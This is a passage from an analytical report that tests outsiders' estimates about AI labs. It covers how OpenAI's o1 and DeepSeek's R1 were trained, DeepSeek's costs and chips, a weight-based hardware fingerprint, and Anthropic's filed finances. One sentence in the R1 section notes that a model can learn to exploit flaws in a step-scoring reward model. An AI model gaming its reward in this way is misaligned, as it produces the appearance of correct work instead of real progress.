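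He kept part of his old theory. He still expected OpenAI to use other models to find errors in failed solutions and suggest a better next step, which he admitted was close in spirit to process rewards.

OpenAI's staff gave a similar account. In a video that Rush and Ritter quoted, a researcher recalled discovering that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought worked better than training on chains written by people. This was the "Aha!" moment because the method could be scaled up. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December, and OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed the improvement to more reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. Staff have an interest in protecting their employer's secrets, but these statements fit OpenAI's original description of o1 as a single model.

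### What DeepSeek's R1 added

The best evidence that simple training could be enough came from DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, of which R1-Zero is the more informative. DeepSeek took a language model straight from pre-training and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without any worked examples of reasoning. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek checked the mathematical answers with fixed rules and the code with test cases.

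For each question the model wrote 16 answers. DeepSeek compared each answer's reward, r, with those of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, without anyone having to judge the intermediate steps. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 point each, the rest score 0, and all have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, that question contributes nothing to training.

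During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised version of the paper. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew longer without any instruction to do so, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 74% for o1.

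DeepSeek had considered the more complicated methods but avoided process reward models, which score each step of reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scorer and retraining the scorer takes a lot of computing. In the January version of its paper, DeepSeek also reported unsuccessful trials of step rewards and Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search was difficult because language offers far more possible continuations than chess does, and DeepSeek could not train a reliable enough model to judge unfinished solutions. It cautioned that its failures did not prove the methods could never work.

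Lambert called R1 the "true o1 replication" in an Interconnects headline on 21 January. R1 showed that reinforcement learning on checkable answers was enough to get results like o1's, but not that OpenAI had used the same method. OpenAI might have started with human examples or scored individual reasoning steps for part of the training. R1 was also not entirely independent of OpenAI's work. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose.

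### Scoring the theories

The theories were right about the general direction. In 2023, Lambert and Understanding AI expected OpenAI to use reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning, and both described methods that would use more computation for each answer. OpenAI confirmed both points ten months later. Brown had already suggested publicly that slower, more expensive answers could be worthwhile, so the idea of using more computation came partly from an insider. Outsiders who described this direction only after the release deserve no credit, because OpenAI had already announced it.

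The claim that o1 searched a tree of steps for each user should be scored as wrong. OpenAI's staff described a single model, and the chains of thought that the company published each follow one path, including its wrong turns. Claims that OpenAI used search or step scores in training can't be scored, because the company has not published its method. Calling reinforcement learning a kind of search doesn't save the theory, because the same is true of any system that learns by trying things, and the claim would no longer distinguish search from the simpler explanations.

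Understanding AI judged the project's importance best. A rise from 12% to 74% on a difficult exam was a major advance, even without counting the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch AI later estimated. Lambert was right that Q* fell short of the wildest rumours, but anyone who dismissed the reports as hype was wrong. The letter's alleged warning about a threat to humanity can't be assessed, because the sources didn't specify the danger and no outsider is known to have seen the letter.

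### Why outsiders expected something complicated

OpenAI's past papers were about verifiers and step scores, and outsiders reasonably assumed that its next system would build on them. But a company that has started keeping its best methods secret will mainly publish what it tried earlier. Brown's background strengthened the impression because his poker programs had depended on search. AlphaGo was a famous precedent for using search, and the name Q* seemed to fit. Lambert had briefly considered that the name might just be the standard reinforcement learning notation for the value of acting optimally, which has no connection to the A* search algorithm. He rejected this explanation because he thought only a fabricated leak would be so silly.

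Outsiders also had a better reason to think o1's method was complex. Rewarding correct answers was an old and obvious idea, and earlier models had tended to persist in their mistakes. If such a simple method could produce o1, it was hard to see why nobody else had done it. Outsiders underestimated how much it could achieve with a stronger starting model and much longer training. They could not have learned this from the existing literature, and few had the computing power to test it.

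Still, some evidence for the simpler explanation was available the day o1 was released. A reader of Lambert's newsletter recalled concluding at the time that o1 wrote a single chain of thought, because OpenAI had called it a model and its published examples showed no parallel paths. Lambert's early articles then persuaded the reader that a hidden search was quite possible.

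## DeepSeek's chips and costs

DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its training method in January 2025, but outsiders still disagreed about what the model had cost and which chips DeepSeek had used to train it. The company is based in Hangzhou and began as part of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It said that training V3, the model it built R1 from, cost less than $6 million. Investors sold technology shares because they feared that such cheap models threatened Nvidia and the leading American AI companies. Sceptics argued that DeepSeek must have far more chips than it admitted.

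The two sides often discussed different questions. The cost of one training run, a company's chip count, its total spending and the legality of its chips are separate matters. DeepSeek had given a dollar figure only for the training run.

### The $5.6 million training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the work in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price:

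2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so this estimate is roughly what a customer would have paid for the same work, not what DeepSeek paid. It also depends heavily on the assumed price per GPU-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to calculate that V3 should take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure, but priced them at only $2.9 million.

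DeepSeek said plainly that it had left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one part of a system to find out how much it matters. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training almost certainly did not include that model's training.

Omissions like these can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter open model, reports that its developers tried four settings for one stage of post-training, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training.

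### Whether the claimed run was plausible

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better than V3 but took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times DeepSeek's figure, and many people found the difference hard to believe. Much of the difference arises because Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Llama therefore uses about 11 times as many parameters per token, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text.

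Epoch AI checked whether DeepSeek's chips could have done the work in the time stated. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the low numerical precision DeepSeek used, 2,048 H800s could in theory perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 55 days. The run therefore needed only about 23% of that capacity, below the usual 30–50%. Epoch AI thought the harder question was why the run had taken so long. Its explanation was that the model's experts were spread across different chips, which had to keep sending each other data. Without DeepSeek's measures to reduce and hide these delays, just one of the several transfers needed for each token could have taken 11 days over the whole run.

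The calculation shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 as it described, without hidden chips. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported everything. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figure for training tokens, and the same cluster could have processed more tokens at a higher utilisation.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, cited Nvidia's own records in a letter describing its technical help to DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Nvidia credited R1's performance to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. DeepSeek had already used almost the same words in its V3 report, so Nvidia may have been repeating them rather than providing independent support. The cost of V3's final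 run is well supported, though nobody outside DeepSeek has audited it.

### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total chip stock comes from SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in that total and said DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. The H20 is another version for the Chinese market and is much slower than the H100 at the calculations needed for training. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

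Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. These figures don't contradict the headline cost of $5.6 million. V3's training run would have used about 4% of the 50,000 chips for less than two months, and the rest could have served customers, run experiments or traded shares. Patel and colleagues compared the headline cost to one item on a product's bill of materials.

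Patel and colleagues cited High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export restrictions, and job advertisements in which DeepSeek claimed access to tens of thousands of GPUs. But the A100s are an older generation and not part of the 50,000, and employers have reason to exaggerate. Patel and colleagues also noted that Nvidia had made more than a million chips for China in nine months, which shows that the supply existed but not how many DeepSeek received. They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's proprietary model of the chip market for the details.

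Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI data company Scale AI, said in an interview that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s", according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Nvidia could not legally sell H100s to China, so his claim amounted to an accusation of large-scale smuggling. Wang's number may have been a garbled version of SemiAnalysis's, since the firm had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Patel and colleagues objected that 50,000 Hopper chips are "not the same as 50,000 H100", but by then the press had spread Wang's figure.

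Sherwood News found no evidence at the time that DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that the company had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, CTV News reported. The officials published no evidence, and Nvidia had a strong interest in denying that its chips had reached China illegally.

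No disclosure has settled how many Hopper chips DeepSeek had, how many of them were H100s or how much the company had spent in total. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that September that estimates of V3's full cost still ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues were clearly right that $5.6 million was a small part of that cost, but DeepSeek had said so itself. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

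### The $294,000 for R1

The January 2025 paper on R1 did not say how much computation DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left the figure out deliberately, because it would show that the company had more GPUs than it had implied. Epoch AI estimated that the computation cost about $1 million.

DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, in material accompanying the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to its breakdown, the experimental model R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating training examples took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a quarter of the V3 cluster.

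If the disclosure is accurate, it contradicts the suspicion that R1's training would reveal a hidden stock of chips. Epoch AI's estimate was too high by a factor of 3.4, which is good for a calculation with several unknown inputs, but Epoch AI was partly lucky. It assumed that the model wrote 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions at every training step, or 65,536 answers per step. DeepSeek later reported that a smaller model trained by the same method wrote only 512. If R1-Zero used similar settings, Epoch AI's guess for the number of answers per step was 128 times too high, and other errors must have cancelled most of the difference. The answers were probably longer than Epoch AI assumed, and the chips were probably much less busy.

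Many news reports made the cost sound even lower than it was. CTV News compared the $294,000 with the more than $100 million that Sam Altman had mentioned for OpenAI's foundational models. But R1 was built on V3, so the comparable figure is about $5.9 million, which includes V3's training. Both CTV News and TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* described R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips, but that covers only the last stage, which cost $82,000.

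DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s for trials on a smaller model, and the $294,000 figure excludes those trials. This confirmed that it had A100s, as Liang had already said, but not how many.

### Reports of Blackwell chips

By late 2025 the dispute was about Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. In December The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them. Smugglers had supposedly installed the chips in data centers abroad, then dismantled the equipment and brought it into China. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea seemed "far-fetched".

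In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips that were probably in Inner Mongolia. According to Arab News, the official would not say how the government knew, but predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American hardware. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy criticised the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the chips, Deccan Herald reported.

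The newspaper relied on people who said they knew of the smuggling, and the official relied on information that nobody else could examine, so neither allegation was an outsider's estimate. DeepSeek then released its V4 models in April, with weights that anyone could download.

### Traces of the chip in a model's weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined those weights for signs of the hardware. DePue's group, Unemployment Labs, published the results in November 2026 as *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

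Every weight in a neural network needs a starting value before training. Developers normally generate these values with a pseudorandom generator. The numbers look random, but running the generator again with the same initial number, called the seed, and the same software settings produces the same values.

The chip matters because it divides this work among many parallel threads, each with its own fixed sequence of numbers. If three threads take turns filling a row of weights, the first thread fills places 1, 4 and 7. With four threads, it produces the same numbers but puts them in places 1, 5 and 9. The arrangement of the numbers therefore shows how many threads there were.

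That number depends on how many processing units, or "streaming multiprocessors", the chip has. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the counts for a large model, which uses 2,048 threads on each unit.

| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 or H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 or B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 or GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

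Training changes most of the weights but leaves some almost exactly as they were, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training text. Others keep a weak statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces of the starting values, then tested it on weights left out of the search.

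With so many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. The strongest results for the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

| Company | Last model that matched Hopper | Models that matched Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | V4-Flash, V4-Pro |
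| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | M3 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | Ling-3.1-flash |

The two newer Kimi models share a seed and may be versions of one model, so the table may contain only five separate cases. DePue also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

The method agreed with the developer's own statement for all 24 models whose hardware was public, though that record is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies matched Hopper. This makes it less likely that a recent change in widely used software produced the Blackwell pattern, because such a change should have affected these companies too.

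DePue found one other possible explanation. AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts, can produce the same layouts if set to use only 148 or 152 of its units. The two makers' chips round some calculations differently, and V4-Flash contained 377 values that could be used to distinguish them. Nvidia's result matched 363 of these values and AMD's matched none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in this unusual way.

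### What the match leaves open

The traces show which kind of chip created the starting weights. A company could create those weights on one system and train the model on another, so DePue says the evidence supports training on Blackwell but doesn't prove it. Tom's Hardware went further in its headline, reporting that researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned chips.

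Even if DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, the weights can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) said American controls covered where a chip was shipped, "not who uses it". The Information's sources said smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move than large GB200 racks. V4-Flash matched the kind of chip in those servers, but V4-Pro matched the kind in the racks. The V4-Pro match fits a rented data center somewhat better than a smuggled one, but it is weak evidence because smugglers may have moved racks too.

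DePue also estimated the size of the clusters, assuming that each company trained its model on the chips that created the weights. The central estimates were 1,000–1,500 chips for V4-Flash and 2,000–2,500 for V4-Pro, consistent with the "several thousand" in The Information's report. The same arithmetic gives 2,000–2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. However, the number of chips depends directly on how long the run lasted, which DePue had to assume for V4, and the full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000.

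The reports that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips were therefore very probably right, but the claims about smuggling and Inner Mongolia remain unconfirmed. If the US official expected DeepSeek to remove traces like these, that prediction was wrong. DeepSeek is not known to have replied publicly to the analysis.

The method can't settle the older argument about H100s. V3 matched Hopper chips, as it should if DeepSeek's account is true, but the H800 and H100 are both Hopper chips with the same number of active units, so they leave the same pattern.

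### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek has also worked with Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that the two companies had announced partnerships but had so far done very little with Ascend. A year later DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to prepare its software before V4's release but withheld the model from Nvidia and AMD. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that the reason was unclear. In April the press reported that V4 would run on Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

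These reports are compatible with DePue's findings because training a model and running it for customers are separate jobs. DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Nvidia chips and still wanted it to run well on Huawei's. Huawei's early access was therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had stopped using American hardware for training.

### Had outsiders underrated DeepSeek's models?

The fall in technology shares shows that something surprised many investors. It may have been mainly the models' cost, or what investors thought that cost meant for Nvidia's sales, rather than the models' quality. Patel and colleagues reported that the American public had paid little attention to DeepSeek, although specialists had followed it for months.

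Outsiders had good public evidence of DeepSeek's abilities before January 2025. In mid-2024 DeepSeek had published an important part of V3's design, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers, and leading American laboratories had noticed it. Its earlier model, V2, had scored as well as models that needed several times as much training compute. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3 with test results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and outsiders could download the model to check them. People who were astonished a month later had mostly overlooked this evidence.

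R1's results held up on tests that DeepSeek did not choose. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking. Epoch AI judged R1 roughly as good as o1 but suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish the scores that suit them. Epoch put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies.

After the release, some outsiders made the opposite mistake and treated R1 as a unique breakthrough. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month earlier. According to Patel and colleagues, it beat R1 on the three tests for which Google had published scores but attracted almost none of the same excitement.

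## Compute, staff and revenue estimates tested against company filings

DeepSeek does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders can't settle the argument over its chips and spending. American companies must file a prospectus setting out their finances and main contracts before they sell shares to the public. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, published one before its June 2026 listing, and Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an *S-1*, on 26 October. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 had leaked in June. These documents test fewer outside estimates than one might expect, because most published revenue figures for these companies came from the companies themselves.

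### From power and money to chips

Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100 equivalents, so a newer chip that can do several times the work of one H100 counts as several. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains two ways to estimate this capacity for a company that rents its chips.

The first estimate starts from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed data center capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw 1,453 watts. A newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A hundred megawatts therefore supports about 69,000 H100 equivalents with the older chips or 121,000 with the newer ones. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's overall sales about three months earlier, and estimated OpenAI's computing capacity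 at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The second method starts from spending:

H100 equivalents = annual spending rate / (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2024 from its spending on compute. At $1.95 per H100-hour, a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year pays for about 210,000 H100 equivalents. The uncertainty interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, mainly because neither the hourly price nor the spending rate at that time was known exactly.

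When Epoch AI applied both methods to OpenAI, the estimates for the end of 2025 were close, at 1.74 and 1.64 million, but those for the end of 2024 differed by a factor of 1.3. The agreement suggests that the conversions are sensible. However, one method starts from OpenAI's own power figures and the other from press reports of its spending, and neither tests whether its starting figure is right.

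Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 on an internal OpenAI memo, which gave a figure of 1.4 gigawatts. It widened its margin of error because OpenAI, as a competitor, might be biased, then checked the figure against chip supplies and sites. Analysts estimate a site's power from building permits and satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and drew over 600 megawatts. Amazon had disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If these chips made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using 58% of Amazon's supply, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic was between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100 equivalents, depending on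 the share of Trainium.

### What the filed compute bill can check

Anthropic is not known to have disclosed a comparable chip count, but its compute bill allows a rough check. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At $2 per hour, that would pay for about 1.3 million H100 equivalents running throughout the quarter. At $1.50 it would pay for 1.7 million, and at $2.50 about 1 million. The filing supports Epoch AI's view that Anthropic had something over a million, but it can't narrow the range. The comparison is also inexact because Anthropic had added capacity since December.

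Estimates of compute based on spending can be badly wrong. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, xAI's data centers in Memphis. An analyst who divided that $15 billion a year by $2 per H100-hour would infer about 860,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put Colossus 1 at only about 300,000 and described the rest of the deal as part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium, and Anthropic's filings later supported this. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and said that it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its longer contracts.

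Epoch AI's estimate of the size of Colossus 1 is harder to check. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), an article for the share-trading firm Augment, gives more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure of 300,000 is in H100 equivalents, so the two chip counts would agree if roughly a quarter of the chips were GB200s and the rest were H100s. By Epoch AI's wattages, that mix would draw about 350 megawatts, 1.2 times the reported figure. This is close enough to make the estimate credible, but the comparison depends on an assumed mix of chips.

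### What other companies' filings revealed

Before Anthropic filed anything public, its suppliers and investors had disclosed some details of its business. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings to the American securities regulator that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026. Most came from investment funds that held its shares, but others were more informative. SpaceX gave the price of its lease and said that either side could end it on 90 days' notice, and TeraWulf, a data center company, described a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

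Anthropic's biggest deals were the least visible in company filings. Google included its contract in a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon referred only to an "amended commercial arrangement". CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release, but its filings that year did not mention Anthropic. Broadcom disclosed in a filing that it had guaranteed $29 billion of debt for "a customer", but named Anthropic in its press release about the same financing.

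Outsiders can sometimes identify an unnamed company by matching amounts or wording. In the third quarter, SpaceX received $5.028 billion from a "Customer B", and Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Bloomberg had reported that Customer B was Anthropic. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through purchases from cloud providers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI concluded that Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI.

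Even so, the public record gave a poor idea of Anthropic's total commitments. In June, Smalera listed three known obligations, which came to about $176 billion: more than $40 billion to SpaceX, more than $100 billion to Amazon and about $36 billion for leased Google chips. Anthropic's October filing showed commitments of about $800 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Smalera had not offered the list as a total, and Anthropic may have signed some of the contracts later. But anyone who treated the known contracts as nearly complete would have underestimated the total by a factor of about 4.5.

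### Leaked figures and the prospectus

Smalera also compiled the financial figures that had reached the press by June, including first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, which Anthropic had shown investors, and its reported projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter. Augment labelled these numbers carefully but did not estimate them, so their accuracy shows only how reliable the leaks were.

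| Leaked or reported company figure | Reported | Filed | Factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 (projected that December) | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 1.02 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.02 |
| Revenue, second quarter (projected) | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.06 |
| Revenue, first half (sum of the two quarters) | $15.7 billion | $16.3 billion | 1.04 |
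| Operating profit, second quarter (projected) | $559 million | $974 million | 1.7 |
| Compute spending, second quarter | about $6 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.07 |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion | 1.01 |

The 2025 projection comes from Epoch AI, which took it from The Information. By August, Lipschultz and Metz had reported a figure even closer to the one Anthropic filed (*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, 2026).

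The leaks were very accurate on revenue and much less accurate on profit, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. If a company expects $10 billion of revenue and $9.5 billion of costs, 5% more revenue at the same cost doubles its profit.

Some outsiders had refused to believe the leaks. The technology critic Ed Zitron argued in Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that they clashed with Anthropic's earlier announcements and with a sworn statement by Krishna Rao, its finance chief. The announcements were of "run rates", meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a run rate grows by a steady percentage, revenue over the period is:

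revenue = length in years × (end rate − start rate) / ln(end rate / start rate)

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and in April the company said it had passed $30 billion. If it reached $30 billion at the end of March, the formula gives first-quarter revenue of $4.4 billion. Including the $14 billion rate Anthropic announced in February lowers the result to about $4.0 billion. The leaked figure of $4.8 billion was noticeably higher, so Zitron had found a real mismatch, but the company's filing reported $4.7 billion. The announcements had understated revenue, perhaps because companies tend to announce round numbers after they have passed them.

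According to Smalera, Zitron also doubted the reported profit and attributed it to favourable accounting for compute. Anthropic did report an operating profit in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third. People who doubted that the profit would last were right about the next quarter, although Anthropic had given investors the same warning.

### Estimates that outsiders made themselves

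SemiAnalysis, whose accounts of GPT-4 and of DeepSeek's chips remain unconfirmed, has the most ambitious model of AI companies' finances. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) describes the model as built up by product, price tier and type of customer. For example, if 2 million people paid $20 a month and businesses bought 100 trillion tokens a month at an average of $3 per million, subscriptions would bring in $40 million a month and usage $300 million. The list prices are public, but the analyst has to estimate the number of customers, their usage and their discounts. According to a description cited in *(SEMI-)CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2026), related SemiAnalysis work relies on conversations with vendors and data on card spending.

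Only paying customers can see most of the model's output, but two of its published claims can be tested. Fireside Alpha's *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (2026), which contains notes on a July discussion with the team, puts the API's share of Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than 80%. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) cites the prospectus for subscription revenue of $3.2 billion in the first half of the year. That is about 20% of the $16.3 billion total, which leaves about 80% for everything else. The periods differ slightly, and some of the remainder may not be API sales, but this is the best match between an independent estimate and the filings.

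SemiAnalysis also predicted that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic lost $567 million. But SemiAnalysis had excluded share-based pay when it discussed the second quarter, and presumably did so again. Anthropic's own adjusted profit for the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, well above the forecast minimum.

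However, that adjusted figure probably also excludes $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, because Anthropic blamed those charges for its operating loss but not for the fall in its adjusted margin. With those charges included, the profit would have been about $0.5 billion at most. The forecast is best scored as partly right. SemiAnalysis correctly expected a large profit before unusual items, but its forecast would have misled readers who took "profit" in its ordinary sense.

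*AI Value Capture* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $44 billion on 1 May. Anthropic announced $47 billion later that month, so the estimate was plausible, but no filing gives the run rate for 1 May. The article also estimated a 70% gross margin on running models for customers. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. That includes compute for research, so a 70% margin on customer use alone is possible but unconfirmed.

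Epoch AI made a more easily tested forecast in February. It noted that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold, since each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. If both trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August 2026 (90% interval February 2026 to April 2027), at about $43 billion, as gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026) reports. Epoch AI warned that this extrapolation was aggressive, because growth usually slows and Anthropic's already seemed to be slowing.

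Instead, growth accelerated. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* compared Anthropic's announcement in April with OpenAI's statement that it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The two companies count revenue differently, and neither figure came from filed accounts, but Anthropic had very probably moved ahead. Epoch AI's central estimate of when this would happen was about four months too late, though the actual date fell well inside its interval.

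Cape Fear Advisors made the most accurate estimate. Anthropic left third-quarter revenue out of the first version of its prospectus but disclosed that it was 86 times revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024, which had been about $197 million. Allowing for rounding in both numbers, Cape Fear Advisors calculated a range of $16.80 to $17.08 billion, with a central figure of $16.94 billion. A week later, Anthropic reported $16.96 billion in a filing. Because both inputs came from Anthropic, the estimate shows little about what outsiders can learn without a disclosure.

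| Outsider and date | Quantity | Estimate | Disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, July | API share of Anthropic's revenue | over 80% | about 80% | factor of about 1.0 |
| SemiAnalysis, July | Third-quarter profit | over $1 billion | $2.5 billion adjusted, or a loss of $0.6 billion | depends on the definition |
| Epoch AI, February | Anthropic passes OpenAI in run rate | August | by April | about 4 months late |
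| Cape Fear Advisors, October | Third-quarter revenue | $16.94 billion | $16.96 billion | factor of 1.001 |
| FutureSearch, October | Anthropic prices its shares | 24 November | 18 November | 6 days late |

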